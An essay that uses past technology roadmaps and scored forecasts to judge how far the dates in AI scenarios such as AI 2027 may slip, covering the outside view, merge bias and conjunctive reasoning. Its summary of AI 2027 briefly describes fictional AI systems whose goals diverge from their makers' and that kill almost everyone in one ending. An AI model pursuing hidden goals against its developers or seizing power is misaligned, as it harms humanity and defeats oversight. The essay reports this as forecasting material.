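# Technology roadmaps as a reference class for judging year-by-year AI scenarios

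## Roadmaps, scenarios and the idea of a reference class

A technology roadmap is a published plan, usually written jointly by many organisations, that gives technical goals or expectations for specific future years. Chip makers, solar-cell manufacturers and government agencies have issued such plans for decades, and many of the years in them have now passed. Writers on artificial intelligence use a related form, the dated scenario, which is a single detailed story of the future with a month or year for each event. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), runs from mid-2025 to the arrival of superhuman AI in 2027 and on to the end of the decade.

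How often did past roadmaps get their dates right, and when they were wrong, did the milestones come early or late? How did a delay in one step affect the steps after it? How much should that record change a reader's confidence in the dates in an AI scenario, some of which have already passed?

### What a roadmap is for

*Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy laboratory, describes a procedure that starts from a need and leaves the solution open. For example, if drivers need a more fuel-efficient car, lightweight composite materials are one possible solution. A team of experts chooses the product, sets a numerical target and a date for each critical requirement, lists the relevant technologies, estimates when each alternative could be ready, and recommends which to pursue. The team may pursue several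 alternatives at once when the risk is high. Others then critique the roadmap, and the team revises it periodically.

Single companies draw up roadmaps for their own products, but competitors work together on an industry roadmap because some research costs more or takes longer than any one of them can justify. Garcia's *Introduction to technology roadmapping*, an account of the US semiconductor industry's 1992 workshop, describes the result as a set of common targets, the alternatives and milestones for reaching them, and a shared path for research. A milestone is a stated achievement with a date. Milestones are linked when later ones depend on earlier ones, as a new chip depends on the machine that prints it.

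Forecasting is only one of the uses of a roadmap that Garcia and Bray list. A roadmap also helps its authors agree on what they need and coordinate their work, and it can serve as marketing by showing customers that a company understands them. These purposes can influence the dates. A consortium that wants its suppliers to invest, or a firm that wants to attract buyers, has a reason to publish an ambitious date even if nobody involved believes it. A roadmap's format gives little indication of which purpose shaped a date. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) counts eight types of roadmap and eight graphical formats, from layered charts to plain text.

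A dot on a chart that puts the price of a battery in 2030 at half today's level could be a target, a forecast or part of a dated scenario. If it is a target, it shows the price that the people who set it want or need by then, whether or not they expect it. A miss means that the industry fell short, not that they made a mistake, and a hit may be partly due to the target's publication, because everyone worked towards it. If the dot is a forecast, it shows what the forecaster expects to happen, ideally with a probability, and a single miss on a 60% forecast proves very little. In a dated scenario, the dot is one event in a story, and the writer may include it despite thinking it unlikely, because the story needs some event of that kind.

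Scenario planners have traditionally avoided relying heavily on one story. The method began at the RAND Corporation in the 1960s, and the oil company Shell made it popular in business from the 1970s. Gruetzemacher and Paradice say a traditional exercise produces between two and eight scenarios. *What 2026 looks like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, wrote in 2021, tells one continuous story. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contrasts it with the sets of branching scenarios that Shell and the UN's climate panel publish.

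The form also doesn't settle whether a scenario is a forecast. In July 2026 AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a second long, dated story, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* is introduced as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its dates are targets, while those of *AI 2027* were meant as forecasts of a sort, so grading both in the same way would misjudge one of them.

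### The outside view

Judging a new scenario by how old roadmaps turned out means using those roadmaps as a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that their results can be used to predict it. The idea comes from *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), which distinguishes singular from distributional information. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information concerns the outcomes of similar cases, such as how well novels of that kind usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and neglect distributional information even when they have it.

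In planning, this neglect produces what Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy. Scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of missing schedules. Wishful thinking contributes, but the error often persists even when planners are penalized for it. Kahneman and Tversky traced it to an "internal approach", now usually called the inside view, in which the planner considers the parts of the specific job. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather stays normal. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and people are bad at judging that combined chance intuitively. Padding the schedule rarely helps enough, because the padded figure stays too close to the original. Their remedy was the external approach, or outside view, which bases the estimate on how long similar projects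 usually take, without trying to predict what will go wrong in this one.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's own example, which has become the standard one. A team of academics and teachers in Israel was writing a new school curriculum, and each member wrote down how many months the work still needed. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also judged the present team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, when hardly anyone still wanted the curriculum.

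The expert had the information all along and had still written down a short estimate. Experiments by Buehler and colleagues (1994) studied this pattern, in which people hold a fairly pessimistic general theory about such predictions but judge the task in front of them optimistically. So planners can't defend a schedule by saying they know schedules slip.

Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a three-step procedure. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the new project. The forecaster then establishes the distribution of outcomes in that class, which takes credible data on enough cases, and finally places the new project in that distribution. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8%, and roads 20.4%.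 Errors in honest but noisy estimates would scatter around zero, but these estimates were too low on average. He attributes this to optimism, which is self-deception, and to strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters skew the numbers to win approval. Both could affect a roadmap that is also a bid for funds.

The original version had five steps and left more room for the forecaster's own opinion. After choosing the class and assessing its distribution, the expert makes an intuitive estimate, judges how predictable such outcomes are, and pulls the estimate towards the class average accordingly:

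corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, from 0 (no skill) to 1 (perfect skill). In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and r is 0.6, so the corrected figure is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. The same calculation works for dates. Suppose a plan allows 24 months, but similar plans have taken one and a half times as long as promised, which would be 36 months. If r is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 36 − 0.6 × 12 = 28.8 months.

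The choice of r matters a good deal. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) allows adjustments for an individual project only when there is strong evidence that it is better or worse than its predecessors, because adjusting can reintroduce the original bias. That amounts to keeping r low by default. Someone who finds the reasoning behind an AI scenario unusually good will want a higher r, and much of the disagreement over such scenarios could be described as disagreement about its value.

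Kahneman and Tversky noted that the cost of developing a novel product seems to have no reference class, because every product looks different. They suggested estimating the percentage by which costs will exceed the budget instead. This makes unlike projects comparable, because overruns depend on how realistic planners are, and planners have much in common. The ratio of actual to predicted time similarly makes roadmaps comparable, even for technologies as different as semiconductors, railways and AI.

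The method has known limits. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) concedes that picking the class takes "both art and science" and that a forecast based on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes. Flyvbjerg adds that the choice is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, which is the obvious doubt about applying the method to AI. The evidence was also thin at first, and Kahneman and Tversky stated that no one had systematically evaluated their procedures. Almost thirty years later, Flyvbjerg cited experiments in which simple outside-view questions made forecasts more accurate. One of his examples shows a modest effect. Students who first reported their own and their peers' entrance scores lowered their expected performance ratings by 20% but remained overconfident.

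### AI 2027 as a specimen

The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, the project's director, had worked on governance at OpenAI. He wrote the content with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, who has a strong record in forecasting competitions, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it readable. The text is in chronological order, under headings such as "Mid 2025" and "Late 2025". A panel beside it shows numerical forecasts as the reader scrolls, and supplements explain the reasoning about computing power, timelines, security and the goals that AI systems might acquire.

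In the story a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that are good at AI research and speed up the development of their successors. By early 2027 they come close to fully automating coding. China steals the leading model. Within about a year of automated coding, the systems surpass the best humans at every cognitive task, and evidence grows that their goals differ from their makers' goals. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending the committee decides against slowing down, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer design, which works.

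Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played simulations) and comments from over 100 people. They finished the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In a 2026 podcast interview (AXRP, episode *50*), Lifland gave another reason for the second ending: with only one, readers might have thought the authors were more confident than they were.

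He also said that building a story this way, by always choosing the likeliest next step, leads to a future with too few surprises. If some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, the writer will leave it out every month, although the chance that it happens at least once over two years is about 52%. The authors tried to compensate for this, but Lifland thinks they probably did not go far enough.

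They also trusted some parts of the story more than others. AI Futures Project's *About Us* says the group starts its tabletop exercise in April 2027 because that is the last period "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The horizon, meaning the time between when a forecast is made and the date it describes, was two years at that point.

### The most likely year and the even-odds year

The title of *AI 2027* misled many readers about the forecast behind it. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project's response to press reports in early 2026, states that the group was never confident that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2027. That was the modal, or single most likely, year when the scenario was published. The median, the date AGI was as likely to arrive before as after, was 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

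The two dates differ whenever a distribution has a long tail on one side. Forecasts of arrival times generally have one, because the event cannot happen before today but could happen very late or never. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 22% | 32% |
| 2028 | 16% | 48% |
| 2029 | 12% | 60% |
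| 2030 | 9% | 69% |
| 2031–2035 | 19% | 88% |
| After 2035, or never | 12% | 100% |

No other year is more likely than 2027, so 2027 is the mode. But the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until early 2029, which is the median. Someone with these beliefs could publish a story set in 2027, call it the most likely year, and still think there was about a two-in-three chance that the event would come later.

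A long scenario with linked dates is harder to revise than a single forecast. Lifland wrote the first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the scenario had not been changed to match. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, and also that it "would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the whole as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

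The forecast dates have kept moving. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was the start of 2035. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected an AI better than the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

### Three measures

The hit rate is the share of forecasts that came true by their date, within a stated tolerance. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits, so the choice of marking rule changes the result by nine points. The hit rate also doesn't measure the size or direction of errors, so a milestone that came a month late counts the same as one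 that never came.

The slip ratio is the time a milestone actually took divided by the time predicted, so a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long as predicted. Kahneman's team took 96 months against estimates of 18 to 30, a slip ratio between 3.2 and 5.3. The measure leaves out projects that never finish, such as the 40% of curriculum teams that gave up, so an average slip ratio understates the delays in the reference class.

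For a scenario still in progress, the convenient measure is the pace multiplier, which is the actual speed of progress divided by the predicted speed. When a quantity grows exponentially, speed should be measured in doublings. For example, if a roadmap predicted eightfold growth in three years and the industry achieved fourfold growth, it completed two of the three predicted doublings, so the pace multiplier is 0.67.

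At a constant pace, the slip ratio is one divided by the pace multiplier. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put quantitative progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed, which gives a slip ratio of 1/0.65, or about 1.54. The scenario's passage from automated coding to superintelligence takes up all of 2027, between 1.75 and 2.75 years after publication. Multiplying by 1.54 gives 2.7 and 4.2 years, or the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029, which matches the group's own range. This conversion assumes that the pace will hold. The group expects growth in training compute and staff to slow, so it then moves the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

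A slip against the story also differs from a slip against Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own forecasts. By Alexander's summary, AI in the story passes the human level in mid-2027, about 2.25 years after publication. Taking each median as the middle of its year, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 3.25 years after publication and Lifland's was 6.25. If AGI arrived on those dates, the slip ratios against the story would be about 1.4 and 2.8. Neither forecaster would have been surprised by a delay to his own median date.

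## How errors combine across linked milestones

Applying one slip ratio to a whole schedule treats it as a single job. Roadmaps and scenarios consist of many jobs, and a delay to one may hold up the next by the same amount, by more, or not at all, depending on how they are linked. Some links make the final date later than the separate estimates suggest, and others make it earlier.

### Conditions that must all hold

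Suppose a milestone needs five conditions, and each has an 80% chance of holding by the planned date. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a single cause decides all of them, they all hold or all fail, and the chance is 80%. If no two conditions ever fail together, the chance is zero, because their separate 20% chances of failure add up to 100%.

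Most real cases lie between independence and complete dependence. Suppose five conditions each have a 95% chance of being met if research in a field is going well and a 45% chance if it is going badly, and there is a 70% chance that it is going well. Each condition then has an 80% chance overall (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45). The chance that all five are met is 0.7 × 0.95⁵ + 0.3 × 0.45⁵, or 55%.

Multiplication still gives the right answer here, provided that each later figure is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of a step given that the earlier steps succeeded:

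P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In the example, the first condition has an 80% chance of holding. If it holds, the second has an 87% chance. The next three have chances of 91%, 93% and 94%, each assuming the earlier conditions have held. These figures rise because each success is evidence that research is going well. The chance that all five hold is their product, 55%.

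### Steps in series

The probability of reaching a milestone by a fixed date doesn't show how late it is likely to be. Estimating the delay requires a range of possible durations for each step. That range usually has a long tail toward longer durations. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, is a common way to represent this.

If a step's duration follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 year and a sigma (the standard deviation of the logarithm) of 0.5, the step will take between 0.61 and 1.65 years about two-thirds of the time. Its most likely duration is the median times e^(−σ²), or 0.78 years. Its mean duration is the median times e^(σ²/2), or 1.13 years.

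If five such steps follow one another, a planner who adds up the most likely duration of each gets 3.9 years. But if the steps are independent, the median total is about 5.5 years, a slip ratio of 1.4. The plan slips even though the planner correctly identified the most likely duration of every step, because the slow steps add more time than the quick ones save.

| Duration in years | One step | Five independent steps | Five steps that run fast or slow together |
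| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely | 0.78 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Median | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Mean | 1.13 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Middle 80% of outcomes | 0.53–1.9 | 4.1–7.4 | 2.6–9.5 |
| Chance of meeting a plan built on most likely durations | 31% | 7% | 31% |

The means of the individual steps always add up to the mean of the total, whether or not the steps are independent, but medians and most likely values generally don't add up this way. The last column also shows that a common cause makes both the plan's success and a very long delay more likely. Independent errors partly cancel out over a long chain, but a shared error affects every step in the same direction.

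Planners tend to collect most likely values. In the late 1950s the US Navy's Special Projects Office developed the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT) to manage the Polaris missile project, and industry soon adopted it widely. PERT represents a project as a network of activities with uncertain durations. Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, noted that technical staff could usually give only a range and a most likely value for each activity, sometimes for work that nobody had attempted before. PERT converted these estimates into a mean by assuming a particular shape of distribution, an assumption Van Slyke warned readers not to take too seriously. Still, adding means is the right procedure for steps in series. A scenario writer who always picks the most likely next event, as Lifland described doing for *AI 2027*, is adding most likely values unless he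 corrects for it.

### Waiting for the last input

PERT went wrong where several paths had to finish before the next step could start. A large AI training run, for example, may have to wait for chips, a power supply and a working training method. It starts when the last of these is ready, so getting the chips early doesn't help if the power is late. If the three inputs are independent and each has a 50% chance of being on time, all three are on time in only 0.5³ = 12.5% of cases. Schedulers call this tendency towards lateness merge bias.

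*Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a building that needs an electrical test and a plumbing test before completion. Each test has a 60% chance of finishing on time, but the chance that both do is 36%. A third test with the same odds lowers it to 22%.

Real schedules can have far more inputs. GAO also describes the schedule for a Coast Guard ship built by Northrop Grumman. In early 2011, the delivery milestone that most worried the builder had 57 activities leading directly into it and was already five days behind. The whole schedule had 3,920 activities left, but a programme review had identified only one risk. If 57 inputs are independent and each has a 95% chance of being on time, there is a 5% chance that they all will be. To raise that to 50%, each input would need a nearly 99% chance of being on time.

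D. Ray Fulkerson, a mathematician at RAND, identified PERT's error in 1962. PERT replaced each uncertain duration with its mean and then found the longest path through the network, known as the critical path. Fulkerson showed that this underestimates the expected length of the project. Möhring (2012), in *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*, gives a short proof. Let Y₁ to Yₖ be the lengths of the paths. The project takes as long as the longest of them, so it can never be shorter than any single path. Its expected length is therefore at least the expected length of every path, including the one that PERT picks:

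E[max(Y₁, …, Yₖ)] ≥ max(E[Y₁], …, E[Yₖ])

The two sides are equal only if one path is certain to be the longest. Möhring's example has several independent jobs running in parallel, each equally likely to take any time between 0 and 2 years. Each job takes one year on average, so PERT's estimate for the project is one year however many jobs there are. But the last of n jobs finishes after 2n/(n + 1) years on average, which is 1.5 years for three jobs and 1.78 for eight. With eight jobs, the chance of finishing within a year is 0.4%.

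According to Van Slyke, the size of the bias depends on how close the paths are in average length, how uncertain they are and how many activities they share. For two independent paths with equal means and bell-curve uncertainty, the expected delay is about 0.4 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the paths' standard deviations. Two 12-month paths with standard deviations of 3 months would finish after 13.7 months on average. The bias nearly vanishes when one path is much longer than the rest, and Van Slyke thought that many real networks were probably close enough to this case for PERT to work. But *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* (1966) describes a real project with a very large bias, where the manager, relying on PERT, thought the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. Such a large bias arises when several parallel paths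 are similar in length and each is highly uncertain.

PERT could also direct attention to the wrong activities, because any of several paths may turn out to be the longest. Van Slyke addressed this by simulating the project thousands of times, drawing a random duration for every activity and finding the longest path each time. An activity's criticality index is the share of runs in which it lies on the longest path. About 10,000 runs are enough to estimate the index to within one percentage point. GAO recommends the same kind of simulation, partly to work out how much spare time to leave before a milestone.

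Shared causes reduce merge bias, but they widen the range of possible finish dates for a chain of milestones in series. If three inputs come from the same factory and are always late together, the chance that all three are on time rises back to 50%.

### When any one route will do

Now suppose the milestone needs only one of the three inputs. It misses its date only if all three are late, which happens 12.5% of the time, so it has an 87.5% chance of being on time.

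The difference in dates is just as large. If three independent approaches each have the lognormal duration used earlier, with a median of 12 months, a milestone that needs all three has a median of 18 months, while a milestone that needs only one of them has a median of 8. In the second case, a roadmap that lists only one approach and dates the milestone from it would be four months too late. Garcia and Bray's advice to pursue several alternatives when the risk is high relies on this effect.

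Alternative routes can also lead to overconfidence. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how adding up many moderate probabilities can make almost any event seem likely. Someone who sees five routes to a breakthrough, each with a 20% chance, might add them and get 100%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. If all five depend on the same unproven idea, it is 20%. The post notes that people seldom do the addition explicitly and are more likely to say that there are many ways for something to happen, leaving the reader to overestimate the total.

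### Milestones that speed up later milestones

A milestone can also change the speed of the work that follows it. In scenarios such as *AI 2027*, the main example is AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose a plan puts milestone A at month 20 and milestone B at month 30, assuming that reaching A doubles the speed of progress. The work between A and B would take 20 months at the original speed but takes 10 at the doubled speed.

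If the first leg runs at 0.65 of the planned pace, A arrives in month 31 (20/0.65). If the second leg then runs as planned, B follows ten months later, in month 41. If the slow pace continues, the second leg takes 15 months (10/0.65) and B arrives in month 46. Which is more likely depends on the cause of the first delay. A building finished late may delay only one leg, but a field that is harder than expected will probably slow the second leg too.

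These dates still assume that A doubles the speed. The table below shows how B's date changes if A has a different effect.

| Actual effect of A on speed | B if both legs keep the planned pace | B if only the first leg runs at 0.65 | B if both legs run at 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | month 40 | month 51 | month 62 |
| 1.5 times | month 33 | month 44 | month 51 |
| 2 times (as planned) | month 30 | month 41 | month 46 |
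| 3 times | month 27 | month 37 | month 41 |

Suppose a roadmap assumes that reaching milestone A will double the speed of work, so that the next milestone takes 10 months instead of 20. If the speed doesn't change, the next milestone arrives 10 months late, but if the speed triples, it arrives only about 3 months early. Uncertainty about the speed-up therefore makes the expected date later, even when the planner has the average speed-up right. If A is equally likely to triple the speed or leave it unchanged, the average multiplier is still 2, but the next milestone takes 13.3 months on average instead of 10.

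The two errors may also occur together. If A is late because the research is harder than expected, A may also help less than expected. If the pace were slow throughout and A gave a speed-up of 1.5, B would arrive at month 51, 21 months after the planned date. Feedback can also bring dates forward. If the first leg ran at 1.5 times the planned pace, A would arrive at month 13 and B at month 23, even if the second leg went as planned.

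### The appeal of a detailed story

People generally don't do these calculations when they read a plan. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people bet either on drawing a red marble from a bag that was 50% red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people chose the seven draws, although that bet has only a 48% chance of winning (0.9⁷). Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

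In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman attributed these choices to anchoring, in which people start from the chance of a single step and don't adjust it far enough. The two researchers thought anchoring was one reason plans are too optimistic. It also makes people underestimate the risk that a complex system will fail, since a fault in any one of its many parts may be enough.

In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether added detail can make a forecast seem more likely. A story can't be more probable than any one event in it, because the event happens whenever the whole story does. Judging the story more probable anyway is called the conjunction fallacy. Their subjects included 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations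 in 1983, and the geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and their mean was 0.47%. Students similarly gave 2.2% to a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

No forecaster saw both versions, so none gave inconsistent estimates, and the probabilities were all very small. But readers of a published scenario are in much the same position, because they see one detailed story without a plain version to compare it with. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people partly judge how likely the outcome would be if the cause had already happened, which raises their estimate of the two happening together. An invasion makes a diplomatic break easy to imagine, but the probability of both also depends on how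 likely the invasion is.

When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure, although it is part of the first. When they asked how many of 100 men were in each group instead, 25% made this error. When they also asked for the number of men over 55, the share fell to 11%. This suggests that people make fewer such errors when they estimate the parts of a scenario separately.

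### The multiple-stage fallacy

Splitting a forecast into parts can also lead people to underestimate its probability, an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He had earlier warned of the opposite error in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

Yudkowsky's main example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which multiplies out to about 2% for all six. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, in early 2016, Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures, Trump then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

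Yudkowsky found three problems with this style of reasoning. First, people multiply the probabilities of the stages without estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded. Even those who know they should do this find it hard to imagine how much a run of surprises would change their minds. Second, they may treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it, though he didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case. Third, they prefer moderate probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will make anything look unlikely. For example, if someone divides an outcome with a true probability of 90% into 24 stages, the stages must average 99.6% each. A cautious person who gives each stage 95% ends up with 29%.

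Small changes to the probability of each stage have a large effect on the product. According to Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Silver's review of the mistake suggested that his starting estimate should have been 10–12%. Raising the probability of each of the six stages from 50% to 70% would have produced an estimate in that range, since 0.7⁶ is about 12%.

One surprise is weak evidence against a 2% forecast, but Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, found an inconsistency in the forecast that doesn't depend on who won. Every candidate faced a similar series of obstacles, so the same method would have given each of the 17 about a 2% chance. Those chances add up to only about a third, although one of the candidates was almost certain to be nominated. They attributed the error to treating the stages as independent,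 when a candidate who wins one stage is more likely to win the next because the same qualities help in both and winning builds momentum.

The word "fallacy" is disputed. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely, and that he would like to see more examples of how breaking a question into stages performs before anyone calls it a fallacy. In the discussion, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting competition, recalled that its top forecasters did this all the time. I think the evidence on either side is thin and mostly anecdotal.

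A 2023 essay, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, applied the method to AI, multiplying step probabilities of 16% to 95% to get 0.4%. Ten steps at 58% each would give about the same result, while ten at 80% would give 11%. One commenter called the argument "unreasonably conjunctive" because unexpectedly good software could make up for expensive hardware. He compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each to be above its own average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of one half. A co-author replied that the probabilities were conditional and that some would otherwise have been far lower, because progress towards AGI would speed up the remaining steps. That answers the objection about independence, but it doesn't fully answer the one about compensation, since a product of required steps leaves out cases where one step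 fails and a strong result elsewhere makes up for it.

The conjunction fallacy is the greater danger for a reader who finishes a scenario and finds all of it plausible. That reader could estimate the chance of the final event alone, before reading the details, and treat it as an upper limit for the whole story. When someone instead multiplies the probabilities of the steps and presents the tiny product as the chance of the final event, the greater danger is the multiple-stage fallacy. It then helps to check whether the event really needs every listed step, and whether the later probabilities assume that the earlier steps succeeded.

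A scenario can be very unlikely as a whole even if its ending is quite likely. If it contains 20 dated events, and each has a 70% chance of happening on time given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all of them happen on time is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. The last event could still have an even chance of happening by its date, because it may also come about in ways that the scenario leaves out.

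## Large samples of scored forecasts and backtested trends

Several research teams have checked large collections of old technology forecasts to find out how often predicted dates slip. For forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead, the share they found correct ranges from 14% to 76%. Other researchers have used long price records to test how well a simple trend would have predicted prices.

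### Scoring against a window of years

The largest effort began at the Tauri Group, a US consultancy that later became part of Bryce Space and Technology. The Defense Department wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods, so the firm's analysts extracted forecasts from published documents and looked for evidence of whether and when each predicted event had happened. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the first round checked 310 forecasts. In a 2012 extension, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and found evidence to settle 1,055.

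*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), the journal article from this work, counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the horizon in either direction. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. Of the nine attributes tested, including the type of publication and the maturity of the technology, only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

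A follow-up by the same firm casts doubt on the 14% often quoted as the hit rate of long-range technology forecasting. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30% rule to 435 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. The forecasts came from 16 documents, most published in the 1960s and 1970s, and covered population, the economy and natural resources as well as technology. The hit rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20. For technology alone it was 37% (47 of 128).

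The choice of documents may explain much of the difference. The funder of the follow-up picked them partly for their analytical rigour, and accuracy varied far more between documents than between time horizons. In a NASA report from the 1970s, 19 of 28 forecasts were right, compared with 11 of 61 in a 1964 RAND Corporation survey of experts. A sample with more documents like the RAND survey would have had a much lower hit rate.

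The flat hit rate in the follow-up is also less impressive than it looks, because a 30% window widens with the horizon. Mullins estimated the success rate of a random guess by assuming that an event was equally likely to fall in any of 59 years. The window for a ten-year forecast covers seven of those years, so a guess succeeds 12% of the time, rising to 32% for a 30-year forecast, whose window covers 19 years. By that standard, the ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as chance, and those beyond 20 years did only slightly better.

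Mullins compared every method with a single average score for guessing, 21%, and concluded that all of them beat guessing. This doesn't follow for surveys of experts, which scored 17%. The statistical test failed to show that they were worse than guessing, but that doesn't show they were better. The 21% is also too low for this sample, because it averages over horizons from one year upwards and the sample had none below ten. Averaging over 10 to 36 years gives about 25%.

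Forecasts based on numerical trends did best among the methods with a reasonable sample, at 49%. But the comparison with experts rests on very few documents, because all but one of the expert forecasts came from the RAND survey. The two studies also disagree about what experts are good at. Fye and colleagues found that events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen at all, and concluded that experts best predict whether something will occur, while quantitative methods best predict when. In the follow-up, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true by the time of the study, compared with 52 of 78 based on numerical trends.

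### Scoring by a panel of judges

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight technologists and futurists to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive business use of computers, and the worst included human hibernation for months or years.

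About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, but in every other field, fewer than half were. Albright suggested that the capabilities of computers and communications were already rising steadily in 1967 and their costs were falling, so forecasters had trends to extend.

The panel's judges differed greatly in how many of the 100 forecasts they thought had come true, and disagreed most about loosely worded ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Still, Mullins scored a different selection of 32 forecasts from the same book by the 30% rule and passed 12 (38%), which isn't far from the panel's result.

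Kahn and Wiener, unusually, said how confident they were. They wrote that a responsible opinion could be found that each innovation was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, took "very likely" to mean above 83%, because the book's odds imply chances of up to 83% for a second list of less likely innovations. He therefore rejected a more charitable reading, in which it meant anything from 65% to 90%. On his reading, the two men expected more than 90 successes and got about 45.

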